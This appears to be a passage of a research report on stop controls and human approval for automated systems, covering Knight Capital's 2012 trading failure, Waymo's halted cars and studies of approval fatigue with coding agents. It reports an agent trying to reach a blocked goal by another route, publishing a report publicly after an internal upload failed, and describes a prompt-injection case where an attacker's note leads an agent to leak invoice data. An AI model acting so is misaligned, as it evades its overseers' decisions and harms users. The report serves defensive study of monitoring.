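Knight's order router, SMARS, split large "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders and sent them to the exchanges. It still contained a function called Power Peg that Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter used to stop Power Peg once it had filled the parent order. In 2005 Knight moved that counter elsewhere in the software without retesting Power Peg.

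In July 2012 Knight installed new code on the router's eight servers. The code reused the flag that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician missed one server, and Knight had no rule requiring a second person to check. From 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30.

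The eighth server then received 212 small customer orders and kept sending child orders for them without limit. It made over 4 million trades, an average of nearly 1,500 a second. Another part of Knight's software had recorded the parent orders as filled, but this information did not reach SMARS. While trying to fix the fault, staff removed the new code from the other seven servers, which activated Power Peg on those too.

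Knight's main controls against mistaken orders checked them before they entered SMARS, its order router, when the 212 orders were still ordinary. Knight had no adequate check at the action boundary, between SMARS and the market. Comparing the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it would have revealed the problem almost at once.

Knight's main monitoring tool, PMON, displayed positions after trades happened and could not block an order. It sent no alerts and did not show the limits, so whoever watched it had to remember them. It also fell behind when trading was heavy, so the fault that required an urgent stop also reduced the monitor's accuracy. Senior staff saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could stop orders.

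Knight's staff also had no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. The technology team tried to repair the router while it was still trading. SMARS handled at least 1% of all trading in listed US shares, so Knight would have lost business by disconnecting it, though the SEC does not say that this caused the delay.

### The market access rule

Knight had broken a rule meant to prevent this kind of failure. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 240.15c3–5* (2011), known as the market access rule, a broker with direct access to an exchange must have controls designed to reject orders that would take the customer or the broker past a preset credit or capital limit. The controls must also be designed to reject orders that look like mistakes because of their price or size, or because they duplicate earlier orders. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers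 With Market Access* (2010), which introduced the rule, requires immediate reports to surveillance staff after each trade in addition to these controls, so a monitor like PMON cannot replace a gate that rejects orders beforehand.

The controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", so a customer cannot raise its own limit to get an order through. A broker may hand some regulatory checks to a customer that is also a registered broker and knows the final client better, but the first broker must control the financial limits itself. It must also review the system every year, and its chief executive must certify that the controls comply.

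According to the National Law Review's summary of the SEC's guidance, brokers may buy the technology from an independent supplier if they keep exclusive control of it and investigate the product themselves. In practice, these conditions can be a formality. Examiners from FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, found firms that relied on suppliers' controls without understanding them, and some were unsure what their own limits were. A company that buys a ready-made gate for its AI agents could easily make the same mistake.

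The rule separates the controls from the customer but not from the broker's own business. Knight ran both its router, SMARS, and the router's controls. A control group reviewed the controls, but a senior member of the relevant business unit had to approve the group's work, and the reviews never considered that SMARS might malfunction. A related regulation for derivatives dealers is stricter and calls for risk managers who are independent of the trading units or senior to them.

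The SEC (2013) announced that Knight paid $12 million in the first case under the market access rule. Knight also had to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. Knight paid the consultant, who was therefore not financially independent of it, but SEC staff could reject Knight's choice and received the report at the same time as Knight.

### Where harm has no price

A share order has a price and a size, so a broker can add up its exposure and set a limit without judging whether any investment is wise. A wrongful suspension of benefits looks the same in the payment system as a justified one, with the same command and perhaps the same amount. It is wrongful because the claimant is entitled to the money and the agency has decided otherwise.

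Some of the controls from trading still work because they only count actions. A payment system can compare the number of suspensions it receives with the number that caseworkers approved, much as Knight could have compared orders in and out. An agency can also limit how many suspensions are unresolved at once. If HMRC had stopped after the first 500 and waited for the results, and those cases were typical, it would have found that about 300 were wrong, an error rate too high to be due to chance. It would have wrongly suspended about 300 people instead of about 14,400, but the rest of the programme would have started at least a month later.

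Counting does not help when a single action does the damage, such as one email that discloses a patient's illness. The check then has to evaluate the content, and the deployer can measure its miss rate only on cases where someone has established the right answer. Establishing those answers is slow and expensive, and for decisions about people, there may be disagreement about what the right answer is.

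The incentives also differ. Knight bore its own losses, so it had a strong financial reason to build a working stop, but it still did not build one. An agency that wrongly suspends a payment keeps the money until someone corrects the mistake, while the claimant falls behind on rent. HMRC's £3,200 in compensation averages about 22p for each claimant it wrongly suspended. An agency could strengthen the incentive to prevent these mistakes by charging compensation for each one to the budget of the team responsible.

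## Which actions are worth holding, and what should happen after a stop?

Even a fully independent check costs money to run, and people have to wait when it blocks an acceptable action. An organisation therefore has to choose which actions to hold. It also has to plan for what happens after a stop, because a halted system can do harm too.

### A rule for deciding what to hold

A check is worth having if the harm it prevents, on average, exceeds what it costs. In symbols, hold an action when

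p × m × L > c + (1 − p) × f × D.

| Symbol | Meaning | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| p | The chance that the action is harmful | 0.01 |
| m | The share of harmful actions the check catches (1 − miss rate) | 13.6% or 89% |
| L | The loss from a harmful action | £1,000 or £10,000 |
| c | The cost of one review | £5 |
| f | The false-stop rate | 0.03 |
| D | The cost of wrongly stopping an acceptable action | £50 |

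With these values, the right side is 5 + 0.99 × 0.03 × 50, or about £6.50 per action. The left side depends on the check and the loss.

| Check catches | Harm prevented if L is £1,000 | Harm prevented if L is £10,000 | Worth having if L exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.6% | £1.36 | £13.60 | about £4,770 |
| 89% | £8.90 | £89.00 | about £730 |

Human review, the weaker check, is worth having only for the larger loss, while the stronger automatic check is worth having for both. The two catch rates come from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The example gives both checks the same costs, which favours human review. If an automatic review cost 1p, the automatic check would be worth having for any loss above about £170, and false stops would make up nearly all of its cost.

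Even a poor check can be worthwhile if the proposed actions are often wrong. In HMRC's 2024 pilot, the payroll check prevented up to 13 wrongful suspensions per 100 matches, so p × m was at most 0.13. If each search cost £10 and false stops added £3 per case, a check with a p × m of 0.13 would pay for itself if a wrongful suspension did more than £100 of harm, which seems likely for a family that goes weeks without the money.

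That calculation counts the family's loss. If L included only HMRC's compensation payments, about 22p per wrongful suspension, the check would prevent about 3p of loss per case and look like a waste of money.

### What the rule leaves out

The rule lets small savings on many cases outweigh a serious loss to one person. With the illustrative numbers, an agency that valued a wrongful suspension at £300 would find no review worthwhile, even with the stronger check. But a claimant may have a right to a proper decision even if the review costs more than it saves. Governments can protect such rights by making some reviews mandatory. The 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires a person to make the final decision at the higher levels of its four-level impact scale, whatever the review costs.

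Often nobody knows p, especially for a new agent, but an organisation can work out how large p would have to be to justify the stronger check. For a £10,000 loss, the check is worth having if more than about one action in 1,400 is harmful. To be 95% confident that p is below that, the organisation would need to examine about 4,100 randomly chosen actions and find none harmful. Even then, p can rise sharply when the agent reads a web page containing an attacker's instructions.

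The rule also treats each review as separate, although reviewers tire. Anthropic's testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. For a £10,000 loss, a prompt that costs £6.50 prevents £17 of harm on average early in a session, but only £5 after 50 others, which is less than it costs.

Trivial prompts therefore have a further cost, because they reduce attention to important ones. Suppose 50 trivial prompts come before ten important ones and cause the whole drop in attention. Each important prompt then prevents £12 less harm, a total of £120, or £2.40 for each trivial prompt. An organisation should add this £2.40 to c before deciding whether to ask about trivial actions.

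### Reversibility, reach and sensitivity

Nobody can estimate L for every command an agent issues, so designers use features that are easier to observe, such as reversibility (how easily someone can undo the action), reach (how many people or systems it affects) and sensitivity. Sensitivity depends on the data and people involved, so emailing out a medical record is worse than emailing a lunch menu.

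*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes a gate that classifies actions by reversibility and potential damage. The gate first blocks forbidden actions, then allows any on a list of low-risk actions and sends the rest to a person. Very coarse categories cause the gate to block safe actions, while very fine ones are hard to maintain.

Anthropic combines reversibility and reach in a severity scale from 0 to 10. Overwriting a scratch file in the user's own workspace scores 0, deleting rows from a live company database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10. Nearly identical commands can differ greatly in severity. Uploading code to a team's private store is routine, but uploading it to a public one may be a leak. Anthropic's check therefore looks up whether the destination is public before allowing the upload.

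Irreversible actions seem to be rare, so reversibility is a practical criterion for deciding which actions to hold. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the company's model Claude classified only 0.8% of almost a million tool calls by customers' agents as irreversible (for example, sending an email to a customer). Nearly half the calls were for software engineering, so the share may be higher in other work. Claude also classified each call in isolation, which could miss harm that builds up over several reversible steps. Even at 0.8%, an agent that performs 20 actions a second would trigger 576 holds an hour, far too many for one reviewer.

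Engineers and lawyers can disagree about what is reversible. An engineer might call the suspension of a welfare payment reversible because the agency can restart the payment with one command. Under *Article 7* of the EU AI Act, an outcome that harms someone's health, safety or fundamental rights never counts as "easily corrigible or reversible". The legal view fits HMRC's suspensions better, even though HMRC later backdated the payments. Article 7 governs which new uses are added to the high-risk list, not individual actions, but its criteria would also suit individual actions well. They include how many people the harm could affect, whether those people can realistically opt out, and whether they are vulnerable.

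Canadian departments have to turn such criteria into a score. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 risk questions, including how long a decision's effects last and whether they are reversible. A higher total can require more human involvement. If a department does not know an answer, the instructions are to choose the option with the lowest score. This seems unwise, because a department that knows little about its system could end up with less human review. EBL-Core's rule, which refuses an action when evidence is unknown, is safer.

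### How often should an agent ask?

Even a reversible mistake wastes time if later steps build on it. In *When Should Users Check?*, a paper for the 2026 CHI conference on human–computer interaction, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) model when an agent should pause and ask its user to confirm the work so far. They first watched eight people use existing agents. When a result was wrong, users typically checked the steps from the beginning until they found the first error, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while it redid the rest.

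The model estimates how long all this takes. If each step succeeds with probability q, the chance that the first error comes at the kth step after a confirmation is

qᵏ⁻¹ × (1 − q).

The model multiplies this chance by the time needed to find the error, correct it and redo the work up to the next confirmation. It does the same for every possible k, and adds the time for the confirmation and for the rest of the task. It then works backwards from the last step to find the confirmation points with the lowest expected total time.

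Suppose a task has ten steps of 20 seconds each and the agent makes a mistake at step 2. If the user checks only at the end, the agent has to redo nine steps, which takes 180 seconds. A check after step 5 reduces that to four steps and 80 seconds. If the mistake comes at step 9, the agent has to redo two steps either way, so the check after step 5 only adds time.

The experiment showed the same pattern. Forty-eight people supervised a simulated agent that shopped online, edited images and played a cooking game. Pausing at the points the model selected cut the average time by 13.5%, from 265 to 229 seconds, compared with a single check at the end. It saved about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but made the task 4.5% slower when the error came late. Thirty-nine of the 48 participants preferred the intermediate checks.

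The average saving would probably be smaller in real use. Every task in the main comparison contained an error, but based on the success rates Zhou and colleagues used in the model, about a third of such tasks would have none. Extra confirmations only make those tasks take longer.

The model also measures only time and assumes that the agent can redo any step, but an agent cannot take back an email sent to the wrong person. Zhou and colleagues leave such harms to future work, but suggest mandatory confirmation for high-stakes actions. An organisation could use their model to schedule routine pauses and, regardless of that schedule, put a gate immediately before each irreversible step.

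### Safe states, failing closed and failing open

The safe state is the condition in which a halted system does the least harm. If the welfare agency stops collecting a debt, the claimant keeps the money while someone checks whether they owe it, but if it stops paying a benefit, the claimant may be unable to buy food. An operator who switches off the agency's entire payment system stops both debt collection and benefit payments.

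Designers face a similar choice about what happens when a check breaks. A check that fails closed blocks every action until someone repairs it, while one that fails open lets every action through.

| Action waiting at a broken gate | If the gate fails closed | If the gate fails open | Usually safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend a benefit | The agency keeps paying the claimant | An entitled claimant may lose their income | Closed |
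| Collect a debt | The agency waits for its money | The agency may take money it is not owed | Closed |
| Pay this week's benefit | Claimants receive nothing | Some ineligible people receive a payment | Open |
| Email a customer database | The recipient waits | A stranger may receive the data | Closed |

An agency therefore needs a separate setting for each kind of action. Failing open is also risky, because a fraudster could break the gate on purpose. The agency can limit the damage by paying only last week's amounts to last week's accounts while the gate is broken.

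### When halted cars block the road

Engineers who design driverless cars use the term "minimal risk condition" for a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when a car cannot or should not finish its trip. The car might park at the roadside or, if it cannot get there, stop in its lane. Its safety then depends on where it stops and how many other cars stop with it.

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco affected 130,000 homes and businesses and knocked out traffic lights. Waymo had about 1,000 driverless taxis in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation before they proceed. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requested confirmation at once that a backlog formed. Waymo acknowledges in *Autonomously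 navigating the real world* (2025) that the delays added to the congestion. Fortune (2025) reported that some cars stopped in the middle of intersections and other drivers had to swerve around them.

Axios warned that hundreds of frozen cars could block emergency responders after an earthquake or fire. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation that found Waymo's cars had already disrupted emergency responses.

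Waiting for confirmation is sensible for one car at one dark junction. But if 1,000 cars ask at the same moment and 20 employees spend 30 seconds on each request, the last car waits 25 minutes, with traffic building up behind it. The decision rule treats D as fixed, but here the harm from each wrongful stop grows with the number of cars already waiting.

Waymo suspended its service, directed the cars to pull over and park, and returned them to its depots in waves. It also began giving them more information about power cuts so they could more decisively cross junctions where the traffic lights were out. Instantly halting all their software would have made the blockage worse, because the cars had to keep driving to reach a safer place.

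A safe state may also not last. In July 2026, Waymo cars idling in holiday traffic in San Francisco ran out of charge and blocked the road for hours, according to *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026).

### Work left half done

A halt can also leave a task in a state nobody intended. Suppose the welfare agency's agent records a debt, sends the claimant a letter demanding payment, and then instructs the payment system to deduct money each week. If an operator halts the agent after the second step, the claimant has a frightening letter about a debt that nobody is collecting or reviewing.

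Huang and Zhou recommend the saga pattern from distributed computing, in which each step of a task has a matching action that compensates for it. For the halted debt, the agency would send a letter withdrawing the demand and then cancel the record. Designers can make this easier by putting the hardest step to undo last. They also need to decide who runs the compensating actions. If the halt revoked the agent's credentials, the agent can't run them, and probably shouldn't, so a separate program or an employee needs the access to do it.

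An agent may also try to reach the same goal by another route. When an upload to an internal drive failed at Anthropic, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, and the automatic check blocked it. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They recommend that permission systems distinguish between rejecting one action and rejecting a whole approach. A user who refuses to let an agent delete one folder may want to rule out deleting anything to free up space.

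### Who may restart the system, and what must they show?

Clearing a halt and restarting the system should be separate steps, as they are with a factory machine's emergency stop. Many people should be able to halt a system, because hesitation can do harm, but fewer should be able to restart it. The decision to restart should not rest with a manager whose targets become harder to meet while the system is off.

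Before restarting, the person responsible should have evidence of:

- what caused the fault, or at least which component to leave switched off
- whether the repair works on the cases that went wrong
- which actions the system completed, and which are still waiting
- whether the approvals for the waiting actions still match the facts
- whether the stop itself still works

Waymo's freeway service shows the difference between making a repair and proving that it works. In November 2026, California banned the company's cars from freeways after several incidents, including one in which a car tried to drive past a rolling police roadblock. Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that the company then suspended freeway driving nationwide, kept its cars on local roads, and recalled them for a software update. To justify a return to freeways, Waymo would need to show that the updated cars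 respond correctly to roadblocks and closed lanes.

A system can also restart with tighter supervision. After three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Anthropic's coding agent goes back to asking the user about each action if it cannot make progress. This is questionable for dangerous work, because repeated blocks suggest that p has risen, and the agent then relies on the kind of human review that caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands. Users may read prompts more carefully when they appear only after repeated blocks, but Anthropic's experiment did not test this. For payments or deletions, a company could keep the automatic check running and also require the user's approval.

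A restart is a good time to withdraw permissions that an agent no longer needs. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 agent systems and found that clicks on "always allow" steadily widen an agent's access. None of the systems had a principled way to narrow it.

The organisation can then restart a small part of the work and review every action. If the fault had affected 2% of actions, about 150 correct ones in a row would give 95% confidence that the rate had fallen below 2%. A welfare agency with payments due on Friday may not have time for this and would have to pay last week's amounts instead. The Treasury Board of Canada requires departments to prepare continuity plans for higher-impact systems in case they become unavailable.

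## How often do people catch an agent's harmful action before approving it?

Reviewing every action after a restart does little good if the reviewers approve the harmful ones. Many coding agents rely on this kind of review all the time, prompting the user to approve or reject each command or file change before they carry it out. A miss is a harmful action that the user approves.

In three experiments from 2026, people using ordinary prompts approved between 40% and 86% of the actions they should have stopped. The rate depended on how often such actions came up, what else people were doing, and what the screen showed them.

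### One dangerous command in a working session

The worst result comes from the largest experiment, which Anthropic ran on Claude Code, its coding agent. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, the text of one ordinary permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Approving it did no damage because only the text had changed.

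Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected the command. Anthropic's automated classifier, which reviews each action, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The company also reports how often the testers and the classifier disagreed, and subtraction gives the remaining numbers.

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester rejected it** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 |

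The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the automated check missed. A company that blocked any command rejected by either the check or a tester would reduce its miss rate from 11.0% to 10.4%. If the testers' misses had been independent of the check's, the testers would have caught about 16. People were a weak second check partly because they tended to miss the same commands as the automated check.

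The testers' catch rate fell to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's stayed flat during a session. This is consistent with approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the drop reflects a comparison between different people. Those who reached 50 prompts may have been clicking through them quickly from the start.

With so many testers, the 13.6% has a margin of error of only about two percentage points. It is less certain how well the figure applies elsewhere. Testers had no files of their own to lose and may have assumed that the vendor would not let them break anything, but people usually take more care when they know they are being evaluated. Anthropic also gives no false-stop rate for the testers or the check, so a buyer can't tell how often either one stopped harmless actions.

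Anthropic had an interest in the result, which it published to justify making the automated check the default. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI tools, accepts that constant requests for approval do not make people behave safely. But Willison points out that the check would still have let 11% of the commands through, and wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems. That advice is hard to reconcile with its own figures unless people read such changes much more carefully than routine prompts.

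### Approval fatigue in real use

Some evidence suggests that people read certain requests more carefully than others. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, but that rate alone is weak evidence of how carefully they read when most commands are harmless. They reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. Plans come up less often than commands, describe the work in ordinary language, and concern things users have opinions about. Many of those rejections are probably requests to build something differently rather than objections to a dangerous action, so the 39% suggests that users are paying attention but doesn't measure how often they catch harmful actions.

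Many users avoid the prompts altogether. They can run the agent in a sandbox, which takes work to configure, or switch off every prompt, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The company's August figures show that 62% of users had at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts off. Others had written rules that approve any Python command in advance. Since a Python program can delete files or send data, such a rule permits almost anything.

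Without an automated check, these users would realistically have no check at all. That may partly explain why the automated check also did better in the company's data from real sessions. Among sessions that its safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% under the automated check. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and an AI model graded the harm.

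Approval fatigue should also show up over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly checked code that agents had submitted to open-source projects. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in people's earliest reviews to 42.4% in their latest, while comments on the code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Approvals of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same period, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient.

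Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation, arguing that reviewers with well-founded trust would approve more but inspect just as closely. But better code could also explain the drop in comments, because it gives reviewers less to comment on. The agents received updates during the study and nobody measured the quality of their code, so some of the extra approvals may have been deserved.

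Knowing about the risks does not seem to make people more careful. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), 203 developers described how they supervise coding agents, and 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was almost as high (61%) among those who carefully read most or all of the agent's code. Developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents were more likely to approve without close review than those who had not (70% against 43%). This gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much people used agents, which could have explained it because heavy users may both hear about more problems and face more prompts.

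In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, about 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them, and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Most said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, which is sensible if the prompt makes clear that a command will do one of those things. These answers are self-reported and probably make people seem more careful than they are.

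People who read less before approving actions may supervise an agent just as much. New users let Claude Code approve everything in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users grant it more freedom, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. But Wu and colleagues note that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often. Some of them may have switched from reviewing each action in advance to stopping the agent when they see a problem. That is reasonable when mistakes are slow and reversible, but it is a poor choice when a single command can erase a disk.

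### Standing rules that postpone the decision

Yan's experiment suggests that users often don't decide in advance, even though doing so could help them avoid fatigue. In the experiment, a simulated assistant handled a day of emails, a trip to the airport and some tidying up afterwards. Its seven overreaching actions included reading private messages and buying a $25 lounge pass.

One group set standing rules, another approved each action, and a third relied on an automated reviewer that referred some actions to them.

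| | Approve each action | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Overreaching actions approved when asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| All overreaching actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Time spent, including setting rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

The automated reviewer referred all seven overreaching actions to the participants, along with three necessary ones. The participants then approved nearly half of the seven, which a company would have missed if it had tested only the reviewer, because the reviewer's own miss rate was zero.

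The standing rules blocked the least because most of them were set to "ask". Most of the overreaching actions therefore triggered prompts, and participants approved two-thirds of those. Yan's experiment was not designed to find out why they approved so many. The warier participants may have chosen "never", leaving more permissive people to answer the prompts. That cannot be the full explanation, because 60% of all overreaching actions went ahead even though "never" rules automatically blocked 31 of them, compared with 40% among people who approved each action. Writing a rule may also have made people feel that they had already taken a precaution.

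People also approved actions they had earlier said the assistant should never take. Before the simulated day began, participants answered questions about similar or identical actions. Participants in the standing-rules group later received 56 prompts about actions they had ruled out, and they approved 24 of them. Participants in all three groups still felt highly in control, so a deployer cannot tell from satisfaction surveys whether its prompts work.

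"Overreach" in this experiment was sometimes harmless or even welcome. Nearly everyone let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight. Excluding that action lowers the approval rates in the table somewhat, to 32%, 40% and 61%, but doesn't change their order. No real money or messages were at stake. Yan also recruited about half of the standing-rules group later, without random assignment. The gap was at least as large among the original participants, though only 16 of them had set rules.

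### Harmless steps that add up to a forbidden result

Even a careful reader can miss harm that is not visible in the request. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give this example:

1. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and to send the external auditor summary totals only.
2. The agent reads a supplier's note that contains an attacker's instructions, and copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv.
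3. The agent asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor.

The agent has permission to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is ordinary. A person who sees only the last request has no reason to refuse it. Tying the approval to the exact action, as EBL-Core does, would not help, because the action doesn't change after the approval. Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative failure, in which each step looks acceptable but the steps together break the user's original instruction.

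To find out what a reviewer needs to see, researchers asked 80 unpaid volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of them harmful. The volunteers made 960 decisions in total, with 20 people using each of four screens.

| Screen | What the reviewer saw | Miss rate | False-stop rate | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | A short description of the action | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16 s |
| Exact details | The tool call in full | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23 s |
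| Full log | Also the user's original instruction and every earlier step, in order | 32.5% | 12.5% | 39 s |
| Linked evidence | The same facts as the log, with the relevant steps linked and their combined effect stated | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33 s |

In the invoice example, the last screen showed that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The user's words, "summary totals only", appeared next to this information, and the reviewer had to decide whether the two conflicted.

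Most of the improvement came from adding facts. The miss rate fell by 22.5 percentage points between the ordinary prompt and the full log, and by another 8.3 points when the screen organised the same facts better. After adjustment for differences between people and scenarios, the second reduction was 7.9 points, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase, so better organisation may have made no difference to what people approved. It seems to have saved some time, but it did not help with harm that depended on a chain of several steps, where people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with each of the two screens.

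False-stop rates rose as miss rates fell, which matters more when harm is rare. Suppose only 100 of 10,000 requests are harmful and people judge the requests as the volunteers did.

| | Ordinary prompt | Linked evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests stopped (of 100) | 45 | 76 |
| Acceptable requests blocked (of 9,900) | 825 | about 1,400 |
| Reviewing time, at the median | 45 hours | 92 hours |

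The better screen would stop 31 more harmful requests, but it would also cause nearly 580 more false stops and add 47 hours of work. That trade-off is worthwhile for sending out a company's invoices but not for renaming files.

People would probably not do as well as the volunteers over 10,000 requests. Half of the requests in this experiment were harmful, as were seven of the 18 in Yan's, and judging them was most of what participants had to do. Anthropic's testers met a single dangerous command in the middle of other work, which is closer to an ordinary working day. This difference probably explains much of the gap between their 86% miss rate and the other miss rates.

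Hossain and colleagues also tested the monitor, the software that collects the evidence for their screen. It records which data went into each file, without relying on the agent's account, and compares the result of a proposed action with the user's instruction. It detected 107 of 120 violations (89.2%), missed seven, and returned "unknown" for the other six. It raised five false alarms on 120 harmless cases. When an alarm or an "unknown" automatically blocked the action, the share of attacks in which one agent caused a forbidden effect fell from 43.3% to 5.0%. The number of harmless tasks that agent completed also fell, from 104 to 100 of 120.

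The monitor detected 86% of cumulative violations with its memory of earlier steps and 20% without it. A reviewer who can't see the history works under similar conditions. The monitor also needs complete records. When some events were missing from its log, detection fell to 64%, and blocking every unknown case reduced the completion of harmless tasks to 77%. A company whose agents use many outside tools may find complete records hard to obtain.

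### Prompts that nobody could have judged

Public reports suggest that both tired users and bad prompts contribute to failures of review. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing file access. Some described actual losses, and others described attacks that researchers had demonstrated or weaknesses they had found. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of the reports. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt did not tell the user enough to decide. A few involved both.

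In one example, a user asked an agent to replace a single word in a file. The approval prompt showed a dense shell script that checked whether the file existed, edited it and searched the result. The prompt also had an option to allow the editing command without asking in future. Short commands can be just as opaque. `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the file contains. Willison describes a similar trap, in which a software package contains instructions for the agent to fetch files with a second package that steals data. Even a careful, well-rested expert might approve either command.

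Among the reports that made clear whether the user could recover, 40% described harm that could not be fully reversed, and 31% described an easy recovery. People are more likely to report a wiped drive than a lost scratch file, so the true share of irreversible harm is probably lower. We also can't tell from these reports how often prompts work, since people rarely report an accident that a prompt prevented.

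Zhong and colleagues propose asking users to approve the results of an agent's commands instead of the commands themselves. Their file system, YoloFS, lets the agent work on what looks like the user's disk but keeps every change separate. At the end, the user sees a list of the files the agent added, changed or deleted, and accepts or discards the changes. This moves the action boundary for file changes from each command to one final decision. The agent can also inspect and undo the effects of its own commands. In 11 test tasks with hidden damage, agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the user could still reject the damage at the final review.

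Once an agent has read a password, nobody can undo it, so YoloFS still requires approval before an agent opens sensitive files. The prompt names the file instead of showing the command. For everything else, the method depends on a person reading one list of changed files at the end of the session. A list of 400 files could bring the fatigue back.

### Better and worse prompts

Deployers should ask for approval less often, but that is not enough. Anthropic's testers did much worse after 50 prompts, yet Yan's participants were no more careful with ten prompts than with 18. Reducing the number of prompts probably helps most in long sessions, and only if something reliable, such as a fixed rule or a file system that can undo changes, handles the actions that no longer produce a prompt.

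The content of the approval prompt also matters. Wang and colleagues describe systems that ask for approval of a whole plan instead of each step. Devin, a coding agent, does this and then asks again when the code is ready to merge. The high rejection rate for Claude's plans suggests that people engage with requests to approve a plan. But the final action still needs its own check, and a sensible plan can give false reassurance.

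Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, found that people missed errors made by an agent that browses the web. In one task, participants used the agent to calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and ten of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In a later study, people who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. A redesigned screen that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped 12 participants find errors faster. It did not make them meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error they were more confident than before. These studies are very small, but they are a good reason to test a new screen with planted errors before trusting it.

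The most useful prompts seem to give people a fact they can check. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected diffs, which show what changed in a file, were less likely to approve destructive commands or access to secrets. This is only a correlation, since careful people may be more likely to inspect diffs, but it is consistent with the gains that Hossain and colleagues found from adding evidence.

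In the welfare example, a poor prompt would show the caseworker `set_status 4417 S` for approval, 200 times a day. A better one would appear only for suspensions and read: "Stop this family's £40 a week from Friday. Evidence: outbound flight on 3 June, no return found. Payroll search: not done." Each fact would link to its record. The caseworker could then run the payroll search before answering.

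## Do professionals override automated recommendations about other people?

A prompt that shows a caseworker the missing payroll search helps only if the caseworker has the time and authority to run it. Caseworkers, recruiters, loan officers and judges have training that most users of coding agents lack, but their mistakes usually harm someone else. In one large experiment, professionals overrode automated recommendations almost half the time, though it is much less clear that they override the right ones.

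### Green's argument against oversight rules

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 policies, including laws and guidance documents. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some require that officials remain free to depart from the system's output, and some require "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that all of them require people to do something they cannot do reliably.

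Agencies often adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to spot its mistakes, which is harder than making the original decision. Automation bias adds to the difficulty, and it persists after training and explicit instructions to verify the output. When police in London checked matches from a live facial recognition system, they judged three times as many to be correct as actually were.

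Officials can also make decisions worse by overriding automated recommendations. American judges have frequently overridden recommendations to release defendants before trial, and have often been harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. Explanations don't reliably help, because they can make people trust a recommendation more even when it is wrong.

Green also objects that promising human review lets an agency adopt a system it would otherwise have to defend, and gives the agency someone to blame when the system fails. This objection would hold even if reviewers were better at their job. After Detroit police arrested a man on a false facial recognition match, the police chief, who had also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, blamed "sloppy" investigative work.

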